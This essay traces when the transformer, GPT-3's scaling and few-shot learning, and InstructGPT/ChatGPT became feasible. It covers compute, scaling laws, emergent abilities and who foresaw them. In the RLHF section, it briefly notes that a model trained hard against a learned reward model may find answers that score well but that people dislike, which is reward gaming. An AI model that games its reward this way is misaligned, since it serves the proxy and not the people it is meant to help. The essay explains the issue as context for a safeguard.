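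Parikh and colleagues called their method "trivially parallelizable", but they expected this to speed up answers once a system was in use and did not suggest that it would let developers train much larger networks. They also qualified their conclusion about comparing words with "at least for this task". They therefore described most of the combination but not the ability it would produce. A reader in 2016 would have seen an efficient method for a narrow problem, and a gain of half a percentage point from self-attention.

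The data were public because a yearly translation workshop released them for its competition. The workshop's *translation task* page for 2014 lists about 50 million words per language from Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, along with news commentary and web text. As with ImageNet, contest organisers had supplied data for a method that did not yet exist.

The chips were probably not essential. Nvidia announced the P100 on 5 April 2016, as Smith (2016), in *NVIDIA Announces Tesla P100 Accelerator*, reported. Vaswani and colleagues trained their larger model on eight of them in 3.5 days. They estimated that a P100 does 9.5 trillion operations a second, compared with 6.0 trillion for the older M40 and 2.8 trillion for the K80. If the model fitted into memory, the same training would have taken

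3.5 × 9.5 ÷ 6.0 = 5.5 days on eight M40s, or

3.5 × 9.5 ÷ 2.8 = 12 days on eight K80s.

A large company could easily have waited that long. Layer normalisation was then the last published ingredient to arrive, and the transformer was an overhang for about eleven months.

The transformer may have been possible earlier, because some of its parts, such as the Adam optimizer, may have been replaceable. A 2017 reviewer who rebuilt the transformer found that simple gradient descent, which works for LSTMs, seemed to fail. But when Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers with a version of gradient descent, using settings from later research, the error fell with compute at nearly the same rate as with Adam. Training was less stable, though, and a team that tried a transformer without Adam in 2014 might still have concluded that the design didn't work.

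### How large the gain was

The team trained a base model with 65 million weights in 12 hours and a big one with 213 million in 3.5 days. The table compares the two models' BLEU scores with the best earlier results from single networks and from ensembles, which combine several networks.

| System | English–German | English–French | Operations to train, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single network | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10^19 |
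| Best earlier ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10^19 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10^18 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.0 | 2.3 × 10^19 |

The French score of 41.0 comes from the conference version of the paper by Vaswani and colleagues, and a later revision gives 41.8. With the original score, the transformer beat every individual network but not the best ensemble.

As with AlexNet, the size of the jump depends on the baseline. The best English–German score for a single network rose from 24.6 in September 2016 to 26.0 in January 2017, or about 0.36 points a month. The transformer added 2.4 points in the next five months, which would have taken six or seven months at that rate, so against this baseline there was hardly a jump. However, the best ensemble score rose only from 26.30 to 26.36 between September 2016 and May 2017, and the transformer beat it by 2 points a month later.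 Neither baseline has more than a few data points.

The transformer's savings in compute were more striking than its gains in translation quality. The base model beat every earlier system on English to German, using about a third as much compute as the least compute-intensive of those for which the paper gives a figure, and 4% as much as the best ensemble. An observer who looked only at translation quality would have had more reason to be impressed by attention in 2014, which added 9 points.

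### How the team remembers it

The eight researchers described the project's origins in interviews about seven years later. Uszkoreit recalled that he had worked on self-attention from about 2014 and suspected it could replace recurrent networks altogether because it suited parallel chips so well. People "raised their eyebrows", he said, because this meant discarding the existing designs. His father, a well-known computational linguist, was one of the doubters. After the 2016 paper, Uszkoreit wanted to try larger tasks, but his co-authors preferred to use the method in Google's products.

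Uszkoreit then recruited Illia Polosukhin and Ashish Vaswani, and the three wrote an internal design document titled "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks". Another colleague, Mat Kelcey, remembers telling a member of the team that he wasn't sure the idea would work, and now calls this the biggest incorrect prediction of his life.

The early results partly supported the doubters. According to Uszkoreit, the first versions were about as good as the best alternatives to LSTMs, but no better than LSTMs themselves. That changed in 2017, after Noam Shazeer overheard a conversation about the project in a corridor, joined the team and wrote his own version of the code. The team then tried many combinations of small changes, removing whatever didn't help.

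These are recollections rather than predictions, but the 2017 paper supports parts of them. A footnote credits Uszkoreit with proposing to replace recurrent networks with self-attention, and new code by Łukasz Kaiser and Aidan Gomez with "greatly improving results". If the design document's contents match its title, at least three people had proposed the combination in writing before it worked. But the document was internal, so no outsider could have acted on it.

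The list of published ingredients therefore leaves out the important work of choosing settings and fixing code, which is hard to see from outside and even harder to date. In late 2016, an outsider who had assembled every part in the table might well have got a network no better than an LSTM and given up.

### What reviewers and authors expected

The conference reviews from 2017 are better evidence of what specialists thought then. NIPS (2017), the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, published three. The first reviewer wrote that none of the underlying techniques was "strikingly novel", but called their combination, and the details needed to make it work, a major achievement. This reviewer expected a significant impact on language processing "almost instantly", and reported that many people were already trying to replicate the results. The second reviewer called the architecture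 "entirely novel" and asked for a test on long sentences. The third reviewer wrote only briefly and hoped for a more detailed version.

The second reviewer put the improvement at about 1 BLEU point, not 2. An abstract by Vaswani and colleagues in the conference's records gives an English–German score of 27.5, so the reviewers had probably seen an earlier draft with a smaller lead, which makes their enthusiasm more impressive.

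The reviewers predicted that the transformer would spread, but they wrote after the first results were out, so they didn't foresee the transformer itself. They discussed it as a tool for turning one sequence into another, such as a sentence into its translation, and none wrote about what a much larger transformer might do.

Vaswani and colleagues wrote that they planned to apply the transformer to images, audio and video, and Uszkoreit reported in an August 2017 post that work on images and video had begun. They were right about where the design would be useful. They also noted in the paper that larger models did better, "as expected". But neither the paper nor the post proposed training a very large transformer on general text, the approach that led to GPT-3 three years later. Kaiser recalls that Shazeer suggested something like it to Google's executives around the time of publication, when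 he proposed replacing the company's search index with a huge transformer, an idea that even Kaiser thought was ridiculous.

### An advantage that grows with scale

One reason for these modest expectations may be that the transformer's main advantage was hard to see at the sizes people were using. Gundlach and colleagues noticed this while trying to explain an older estimate. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023 (90% confidence interval: 2 to 22 months), which amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. When Gundlach and colleagues tested the period's main innovations on small models, they could account for a gain of less than 10-fold.

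They traced much of the rest to the transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM. For each design they tuned the step size separately and fitted a curve that relates the error L to the compute C:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The 1.9 is error that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The transformer's exponent is larger, so its error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a transformer grows as the transformer's compute to the power of 0.093 ÷ 0.067 = 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore multiplies its compute advantage by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

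The same formulas imply that the curves cross at around 10^13 operations, and that the LSTM would be better in smaller runs. This is an extrapolation, and a small change in either exponent would move the crossing point a long way. But it illustrates how a researcher with a small enough computer could have compared the two designs fairly and picked the one that does worse in larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, switching from LSTMs to transformers made training 352 times as efficient. Dividing compute better between model size and data contributed another factor of 3.7, and the other innovations they tested contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains make training about 3,360 times as efficient. Their abstract for a 2026 conference gave a total of 6,930, which they roughly halved in a revision that November.

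Even the new total is a very uncertain extrapolation. If the gap between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total could range from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the comparison counts only operations and ignores the time transformers save by running in parallel. The evidence that the transformer's advantage grows is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size.

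A small test can hide an ingredient's value, so researchers can test at several sizes and compare how fast the error falls as size increases, instead of comparing errors at one size. This doesn't have to take much computing. The final experiments by Gundlach and colleagues took three days on eight GPUs, slightly less time than the big transformer took on eight older GPUs in 2017. A team at the time could probably have run a similar study, though without some of the settings worked out later.

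Another example is the rule for how to divide compute between model size and data, which researchers corrected in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, suggests that the mistake lasted so long partly because it made little difference until training runs became huge. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods might make small models worse and large ones better, in which case a test on a small model would be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

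This also complicates forecasts based on trend lines, because a forecaster could mistake the delayed effect of one discovery for a steady flow of new ones. If developers keep increasing compute, the efficiency of their models relative to an LSTM keeps rising even if nobody invents anything new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger transformers with one later improvement would appear to gain 63% in efficiency a year when compared with LSTMs, and nothing when compared with ordinary transformers.

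Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that discoveries like the transformer become easier to make as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would outperform an LSTM by so much, perhaps 100-fold instead of the 1,000-fold of a well-built one, that researchers could hardly miss it. By the same reasoning, the developers with the most compute are likely to notice such an advance first, while outsiders who test the same ingredient with less compute may still see little reason for concern.

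## GPT-3 and the growth of language models, 2017 to 2020

Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer to translate, but it had its largest effect on the simpler task of predicting the next word of ordinary text. The company OpenAI began training transformers to do this in 2018. In May 2020 it presented GPT-3, which had about 800 times as many parameters as the big translation model of 2017. GPT-3 could answer trivia questions, translate, unscramble words and add three-digit numbers, although nobody had trained it specifically for any of these tasks. A user only had to put a few worked examples before the question.

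### Pretraining

A language model takes in some text and gives a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. Nobody has to label the training data, because the text already contains the right answer. The error for one token is

L = −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

and the computer averages this over many tokens. Suppose a text reads "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gave "Paris" a probability of 10% has an error of 2.30 on that word, and one that gave it 60% has an error of 0.51.

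*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern published soon after GPT-3 came out, offers one explanation of why learning to predict text could teach a network other skills. A model first learns which letters are common, then how to spell, then which words go together. After that, it can only improve by getting rarer and harder things right, such as who is still alive in a story. Learning these lowers its average error very little, even when any reader would notice the difference. For example, Gwern estimated that a model that always gets the pronoun right in sentences like "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things" would beat one that guesses between "he" and "she" by less than 0.02 bits per character.

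According to MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, Claude Shannon described predicting text statistically in 1948, and Jeffrey Elman proposed using recurrent networks for it in 1990. Pretraining, a newer idea, means training a network on plain text before adapting it to a particular task with labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Andrew Dai and Quoc Le used this approach with LSTMs to classify texts in 2015, and Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder used it for the same purpose in 2018.

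### From GPT-1 to GPT-3

In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues named the work of Dai and of Howard and Ruder as the closest to their own. OpenAI's first model, GPT-1, replaced the LSTM in that work with a transformer. After pretraining and fine-tuning, GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 language tasks.

| Model | Presented | Parameters | Training text | Operations to train |
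|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | About 7,000 unpublished books, 100 passes | About 7 × 10^19 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages (40 GB) | About 9 × 10^19 per pass |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly web pages | 3.15 × 10^23 |

The last column uses a rule of thumb that training takes about 6 operations per parameter for every token. For GPT-3 that gives

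6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23.

The figures for the two earlier models are rougher because they depend on estimates of how many tokens the texts contain, about 1 billion for the books and 9.5 billion for the web pages. OpenAI didn't give the number of passes through the data in its GPT-2 paper, so GPT-2's total is uncertain.

OpenAI dropped the fine-tuning step for GPT-2. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) reasoned that the web is full of accidental demonstrations of tasks, such as an article that quotes a French phrase and then translates it, so a model that predicts such pages well has to learn some translation. They avoided Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, because much of it was unintelligible. Instead, they collected pages linked on the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links that had earned at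 least three points from other users.

The results were intriguing but mostly poor. GPT-2 scored 11.5 BLEU on French to English translation, although the team had tried to remove all non-English pages from its training data and only about 10 MB of French remained. It correctly answered 4.1% of the factual questions in Natural Questions. Its summaries of news articles scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Radford and colleagues judged its performance without fine-tuning to be "far from use-able" in practice.

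GPT-3 kept almost the same design as GPT-2 but had more than 100 times as many parameters. For training data, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, returned to Common Crawl. To make it usable, they kept pages that resembled better text and removed duplicates, which cut 45 TB of compressed text to 570 GB. They added books, Wikipedia and a larger version of the Reddit collection, and sampled the better sources more often.

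### Learning from examples in the prompt

The title of the GPT-3 paper refers to few-shot learning, in which the user writes about 10 to 100 solved examples into the prompt, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the pattern. The model's weights don't change, so it doesn't retain what it learns from the examples after the text ends. The method is called one-shot with one example and zero-shot with only an instruction. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

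| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 44.5 |

On the three question sets, the earlier system had trained on each task and could look up documents, while GPT-3 answered from memory. GPT-3 did badly on some reading tests and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. A software bug had left some test material in the training data, which may have inflated a few scores.

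On LAMBADA, where the task is to supply the last word of a sentence, the value of examples depends on the model's size. Without examples, nothing in the prompt indicates that the answer should be a single word, and a model may begin a longer continuation. Brown and colleagues found that examples raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered their smallest model's by almost 20, so a small-scale test would have been misleading, as with the transformer.

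### The ingredients and the money

| Ingredient | Public by | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Web-scale text | 2014 | Enough words to train on without many repeats |
| Pretraining before task training | 2015 | A use for unlabelled text |
| Transformer | June 2017 | A design that trains well on many chips |
| Chips with fast low-precision arithmetic | 2017 | Cheaper operations |
| Software for splitting a model across chips | 2018 | Models too large for one chip's memory |

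Researchers had already used all of Common Crawl in 2014, though only to learn vectors for single words. Nvidia's V100 chips have special circuits for low-precision arithmetic, which multiply tables of 16-bit numbers. A 16-bit number is less precise than the usual 32-bit one but takes half the memory, and neural networks mostly tolerate the rounding. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) used 128 V100s to train a language model, a type of LSTM, on 40 GB of Amazon reviews in four hours.

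GPT-3 needed the splitting software because it was too large for one chip's memory. At two bytes each, its weights take up 350 GB, and a V100 holds at most 32 GB, so storing the model takes 11 chips and training it takes several times as many. By 2018, researchers had published two ways to divide the work. One gives each chip a few of the layers, and the other divides each layer between chips. Brown and colleagues used both to train GPT-3.

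The technical parts were therefore all available about two years before GPT-3. Someone still had to pay for a training run that combined them. Gwern put the cost of training at around $5 million in 2020 prices. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, supplied the cluster of V100 GPUs.

A long fall in the price of computing had made such a run affordable. MIT FutureTech estimates that training a 2026 frontier model, which takes about 10^26 operations, would cost $9 billion trillion on the ENIAC computer of 1946, $12 billion on the largest supercomputer of 2012 and $105 million on rented chips in 2026. By these figures, the cost fell about 750-billion-fold in the first 66 years and 114-fold in the next 14. Investment in compute for notable models, by contrast, has grown faster since 2012, at 4.3-fold a year compared with about 1.5-fold before.

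Language models grew much faster than that for a while. The big transformer of June 2017 took 2.3 × 10^19 operations to train on English-to-German translation. GPT-3 took nearly 14,000 times as many, a 26-fold increase per year. This was possible because language models started far behind the largest AI training runs of the time. GPT-3 needed about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program trained in 2017 by Google's subsidiary DeepMind. At least one company could therefore have paid for a language model of roughly GPT-3's scale three years earlier.

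### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and compute. The first broad study of this kind for neural networks was *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), by Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu. They took good networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition, and trained them on random slices of the data, each about twice the size of the last. The largest slice was 100 to 1,000 times the size of the smallest, or somewhat more. For each slice, they searched for the best model size. The work used as much computing as a single GPU could do in about 50 years.

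In all four fields the error followed a power law, error = a × m^(−b), where m is the amount of data and a and b are constants. This is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Its steepness, b, was about 0.07 for predicting words, 0.13 for translation and 0.3 for images and speech. Ten times as much data would cut the error by about half on images (10^(−0.309) = 0.49) but by only 14% on words (10^(−0.066) = 0.86).

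In December 2017, six months before GPT-1, Hestness and colleagues published their conclusion that larger datasets and models would "predictably improve" accuracy in many real settings. But their language models included no transformers, and a reader could as easily have found the small exponent for language discouraging. They also found that better designs reduced error without increasing the exponent, and suggested that researchers could therefore compare designs on small datasets. This would have been poor advice for the transformer, since its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

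OpenAI extended the method to transformers in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They left out the parameters that merely store the vocabulary and word positions. If the data are plentiful and the model has the best size for the budget, the error is

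L(C) = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.050

Here L is the average error per token and C is the compute, in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 in total. C₀ is a fitted constant, 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days. For budgets of 1 and 10 petaflop/s-days the formula gives

L(1) = (3.1 × 10^8)^0.050 = 2.66

L(10) = (3.1 × 10^7)^0.050 = 2.37

A tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.050) = 0.89, a fall of 11%. The typical probability the model assigns to the right token rises from e^(−2.66) = 7% to e^(−2.37) = 9%. Halving the error takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

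The power law can't hold forever, because no model can remove all the error. Kaplan and colleagues pointed this out and calculated that their equations contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which is within that range, so it was a serious test of the power law. Brown and colleagues found that the power law continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure.

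Kaplan and colleagues were less successful in their advice on how to use compute. For each tenfold increase, they recommended making the model about five times larger and using only twice as much data, and wrote that "big models may be more important than big data". GPT-3 was accordingly trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that a ratio closer to 20 is best. OpenAI had forecast the error well, but it could have got a better model from the same chips in 2020.

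### Who expected scale to be enough

The scaling hypothesis is the view that simple networks will become generally intelligent if they are large enough and learn from enough varied data. Several people published versions of it, or arguments against it, before May 2020.

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the earliest of these forecasts. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that matching the brain would take about 100 trillion instructions a second, and extrapolated that cheap machines would reach this in the 2020s. Gwern counts this hardware forecast as vindicated. But Moravec named no training method and no particular ability that a language model would gain, so nobody could have predicted few-shot learning from his forecast.

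Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), published the essay *The Bitter Lesson* in March 2019. Sutton argued that general methods that make use of growing compute had repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise in chess, Go, speech and vision. The essay identifies compute as one ingredient of progress, but it doesn't mention pretraining on web text or give any sizes or dates.

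OpenAI's staff came closest to foreseeing GPT-3's abilities. In its June 2018 announcement of GPT-1, OpenAI wrote that learning from unlabelled text "scales well with current trends of increasing compute". In February 2019, Radford and colleagues offered the "speculation" that a language model with sufficient capacity would begin to infer and perform the tasks demonstrated in its training text. This flagged the combination of a large model and varied text. They had also put example translations and example questions in GPT-2's prompt, so its 4.1% on Natural Questions was an early few-shot result. An outsider could have read all this 15 months before GPT-3.

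The clearest published case against scaling appeared a few weeks before GPT-3. *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), by Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, noted that doubling the size of the largest models had recently improved the record on LAMBADA by only 1.5 points, and argued that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". The record was then 68.0%, held by a 17-billion-parameter model. GPT-3 is about ten times that size, or 3.4 doublings, so a gain of 1.5 points per doubling would have brought the score to about 73%. GPT-3 scored only modestly better than that zero-shot, at 76%, but reached 86% with examples in the prompt. The sceptics were nearly right about the effect of size alone on this test, but they had no way of allowing for few-shot learning.

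In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern also recalls expecting diminishing returns, thinking that the curves had started to bend and that further growth might be hard to justify once models reached 100 billion parameters. Gwern argues that Google and DeepMind had the chips, money and staff to build GPT-3 first, but didn't because they did not believe in scale as OpenAI did. The essay quotes Ilya Sutskever, who worked on both AlexNet and the GPT models, as saying that the ideas behind neural networks existed, but data, compute and then "conviction" were missing. These judgements were made in hindsight, but they are consistent with the fact that the technical parts and a comparable budget both existed by 2018.

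OpenAI made numerical forecasts of error, which is a poor guide to what a model can do. Gwern asked whether anyone had predicted quantitatively that few-shot learning would appear where it did, and answered "Not that I know of." Brown and colleagues did call it plausible that the ability would grow strongly with scale, but they published that hypothesis together with the results. In January, Kaplan and colleagues had more cautiously warned that smooth improvements in error "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", just as steady economic growth doesn't reveal the technologies behind it.

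Gwern's essay overstates how far the error fell from GPT-2 to GPT-3. It says the error halved, from 3.3 to 1.73, but the first figure is in bits and the second is in nats, which use the natural logarithm. In nats, GPT-2's error is about 2.3, so the fall was roughly a quarter. The new abilities therefore came with a smaller change in error than the essay claims, which makes them even harder to predict from the curve.

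### Whether abilities appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. One of their examples was arithmetic in GPT-3 models, where accuracy stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. If many abilities emerge this way, developers may get no warning before a model gains a dangerous one.

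Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring often creates the jump. Arithmetic tests usually give credit only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

| Each digit correct | Whole answer correct |
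|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 98% | 90% |

Steady progress on individual digits looks like a long plateau followed by a leap when only fully correct answers earn credit. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

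The Baidu study had already produced evidence for both sides in 2017, though it varied the amount of data rather than the size of the model. On ImageNet, the top-1 error shrank with an exponent of 0.309 and the top-5 error with an exponent of 0.488. Ten times the data would cut the top-1 error by 51% and the top-5 error by 67% for the same networks and images, so the choice of score changes how fast progress appears. But Hestness and colleagues also found that networks trained on fewer than about 25 images per category did no better than guessing. This plateau appeared in the smooth measure of error as well as the all-or-nothing ones, so partial credit would not have removed it.

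The argument about scoring is convincing for arithmetic, but it is less reassuring to someone who wants a warning. For many purposes, only a fully correct answer counts. A computer program with one wrong line may not run at all, so the usefulness of a model's programs can jump while the share of correct lines rises slowly. A smooth measure also helps only if somebody has thought of the ability beforehand and tested smaller models for it.

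Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, suggested luck as a third explanation. When two models differ only in their random starting weights, one may learn a skill that the other doesn't. In their experiments with small models, the results of many such runs fell into two clusters, and the share of runs in the successful cluster rose steadily with model size. A series with one run per size can therefore show a sudden jump or a smooth rise depending on chance, even with a continuous measure of error. Repeating the run at each size would reveal the rising odds of success before most runs succeed. But that is rarely affordable at the largest sizes, and Brown and colleagues could not afford to retrain GPT-3 even once to fix the bug in their data.

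## ChatGPT and instruction-trained chatbots in 2022

GPT-3 had learned to continue text rather than do what a user asked. Someone who typed a question might get more questions back, because web pages often list questions together. To address this, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions, called InstructGPT, and described it in a paper in March 2022. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that combined similar training with a newer model.

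### Training a model to follow instructions

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT in three steps, which they detail in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started from GPT-3 and hired about 40 contractors, called labellers.

1. **Worked examples.** Labellers wrote good answers to prompts such as "Write a story about a wise frog". GPT-3 then trained on about 13,000 prompts with answers of this kind.
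2. **A reward model.** For each of 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine answers that models had written. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each answer a score that agreed with the rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model wrote answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. This step needed no new human work.

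A ranking of nine answers contains 9 × 8 ÷ 2 = 36 comparisons between pairs, so the labellers' time went a long way. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a labeller will prefer A with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If one response scores 1 point higher than another, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers it is 73%, and a 2-point lead raises this to 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. The reward model predicted those choices 72% of the time, close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another, which was about 73%.

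It was still only an approximation, and a model that trains hard against an approximation may find answers that score well but that people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward r whenever the model moved away from its behaviour after step 1:

total = r − β × ln(p_new ÷ p_old)

p_old is the probability the model gave the answer after step 1, p_new is the probability it gives now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and an answer with a reward of 3 has become 1,000 times as likely, its total is 3 − 0.1 × 6.9 ≈ 2.3. The team also mixed in some ordinary next-word training, because the model otherwise got worse at several standard tests, including French-to-English translation.

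### A small model that people preferred to a large one

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. They preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time when both models had 175 billion parameters. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer had to come from a text in the prompt.

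The comparison somewhat favoured InstructGPT because most of the test prompts came from customers trying out early versions of it. But the result also held for prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and for labellers who had produced none of the training data. A more important limit is that people judged how well an answer met a request, and a small model can meet a request well without knowing much. On a test of truthfulness, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 model of the same size.

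Much of what InstructGPT could do was probably present in GPT-3 already. Getting a model to show the best performance it is capable of is called elicitation, and there are cheaper ways to do it than training. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for a text that, placed before the user's request, would make GPT-3 follow instructions. With the better text, GPT-3 lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time instead of 85%. Running the formula for P backwards turns these figures into gaps in score:

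without the text, ln(0.85 ÷ 0.15) = 1.73

with the text, ln(0.71 ÷ 0.29) = 0.90

By this rough measure, an hour's work on the prompt closed about half the gap. A skilled user of GPT-3 could have done something similar in 2020. InstructGPT also answered questions about computer code and sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, although the human examples it was trained on contained very little of either. Instruction training had mostly taught it when to use abilities it had already learned from web text.

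### The ingredients

| Ingredient | Available by | What it contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Paid online labellers | 2000s | Example answers and comparisons |
| Learning from human preferences | 2017 | A reward model fitted to comparisons |
| The same method for summaries | 2020 | Evidence that it works on text |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | Knowledge and fluent language |
| Training on code | 2021 | Help with programming |
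| Instruction datasets | 2021 | Evidence that models can learn to follow instructions in general |
| GPT-3.5 | Early 2022 | A better model to start from |
| Free chat page | 30 November 2022 | Access for anyone |

Learning from human preferences began with simulated robots and Atari games, where people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can write a formula for it. Ouyang and colleagues describe their work as a "direct application" of the method to a wide range of language tasks. Their paper was public from March 2022, almost nine months before ChatGPT, so anyone could read how to combine the main ingredients and roughly how much the combination helped.

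Public instruction datasets mattered less than they might have. FLAN and T0, both from 2021, are collections of standard language tests with an instruction added to each test. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on each collection, and labellers preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT to either version nearly 80% of the time. The researchers attributed this to the public datasets consisting mostly of tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and answering questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

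Knowledge of what people wanted was therefore also an ingredient, and OpenAI had it because it was already selling access to GPT-3. But OpenAI could not have foreseen ChatGPT's popularity from these customers' prompts. Only 8.4% of them were chat, perhaps because nobody had yet given people a convenient place to talk with these models.

### Near-equivalents

Other laboratories were close behind OpenAI, or possibly ahead. Google had published papers on two chatbots, Meena in 2020 and LaMDA later. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, discussed them in a 2024 interview with Patel, *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*. Schulman thought they were very good at chat but mainly for fun, such as playing a character, and could not help a programmer tidy up code.

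Google may have had something better in private. *赛博义父Tibo爆料：谷歌早一年就做出了ChatGPT，硬是没敢发！* (Jay, 2026) reports that Thibault Sottiaux, an engineer who worked at DeepMind and later moved to OpenAI, recalled in 2026 that an internal Google chatbot called LMChat was nearly ChatGPT a year early. He said Google was too nervous to release a product that might hurt its search business. This is one former employee's memory, and "nearly" could cover a large difference in quality. The evidence is better for Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff. In April 2022 it published a paper on an assistant it had trained with human comparisons, but it did not release the assistant to the public that year.

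Schulman also told Patel that OpenAI had released another instruction-following model shortly before ChatGPT, and that adding a chat page to it would have come "decently close". He thought outsiders who could fine-tune GPT-3.5 might also have come close, though they would have needed several rounds of people correcting the model's answers. So by late 2022 the ability was an overhang in at least two companies, and probably three. Because several teams built much the same thing independently, the next step was probably clear to specialists.

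### The ability and its popularity

ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT, an OpenAI project in which a model answered questions using a web browser. People often ask follow-up questions, so Schulman's team decided the next version should hold a conversation. They worked on it for most of 2022. GPT-4 finished training in August, and its early versions impressed the staff so much that, in Schulman's words, people "forgot about chat for a little while".

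Other recollections from OpenAI are similar. Lenny Bogdonoff, who worked on WebGPT, writes that most staff did not see how significant the chat interface was compared with alternatives such as code completion, according to New Savanna's *Inside ChatGPT, keeping the lights on while bailing out the hold* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told *Forbes* that "none of us were that enamored by it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company had shelved the chatbot that autumn in favour of more specialised products, but revived it in November when those failed to catch on with its own staff.

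Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative. The table of ingredients supports this. Someone who tracked only what the best models could do would have noticed little change when ChatGPT was released on 30 November 2022.

The main surprise was the number of users. Before the launch, some OpenAI employees bet on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an article in *The Atlantic* that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT passed a million users within five days. Brockman, OpenAI's president, had told staff not to expect more than one tweet thread with 5,000 likes, as Business Insider's *OpenAI's president had no idea ChatGPT would be such a hit* (2023) reports.

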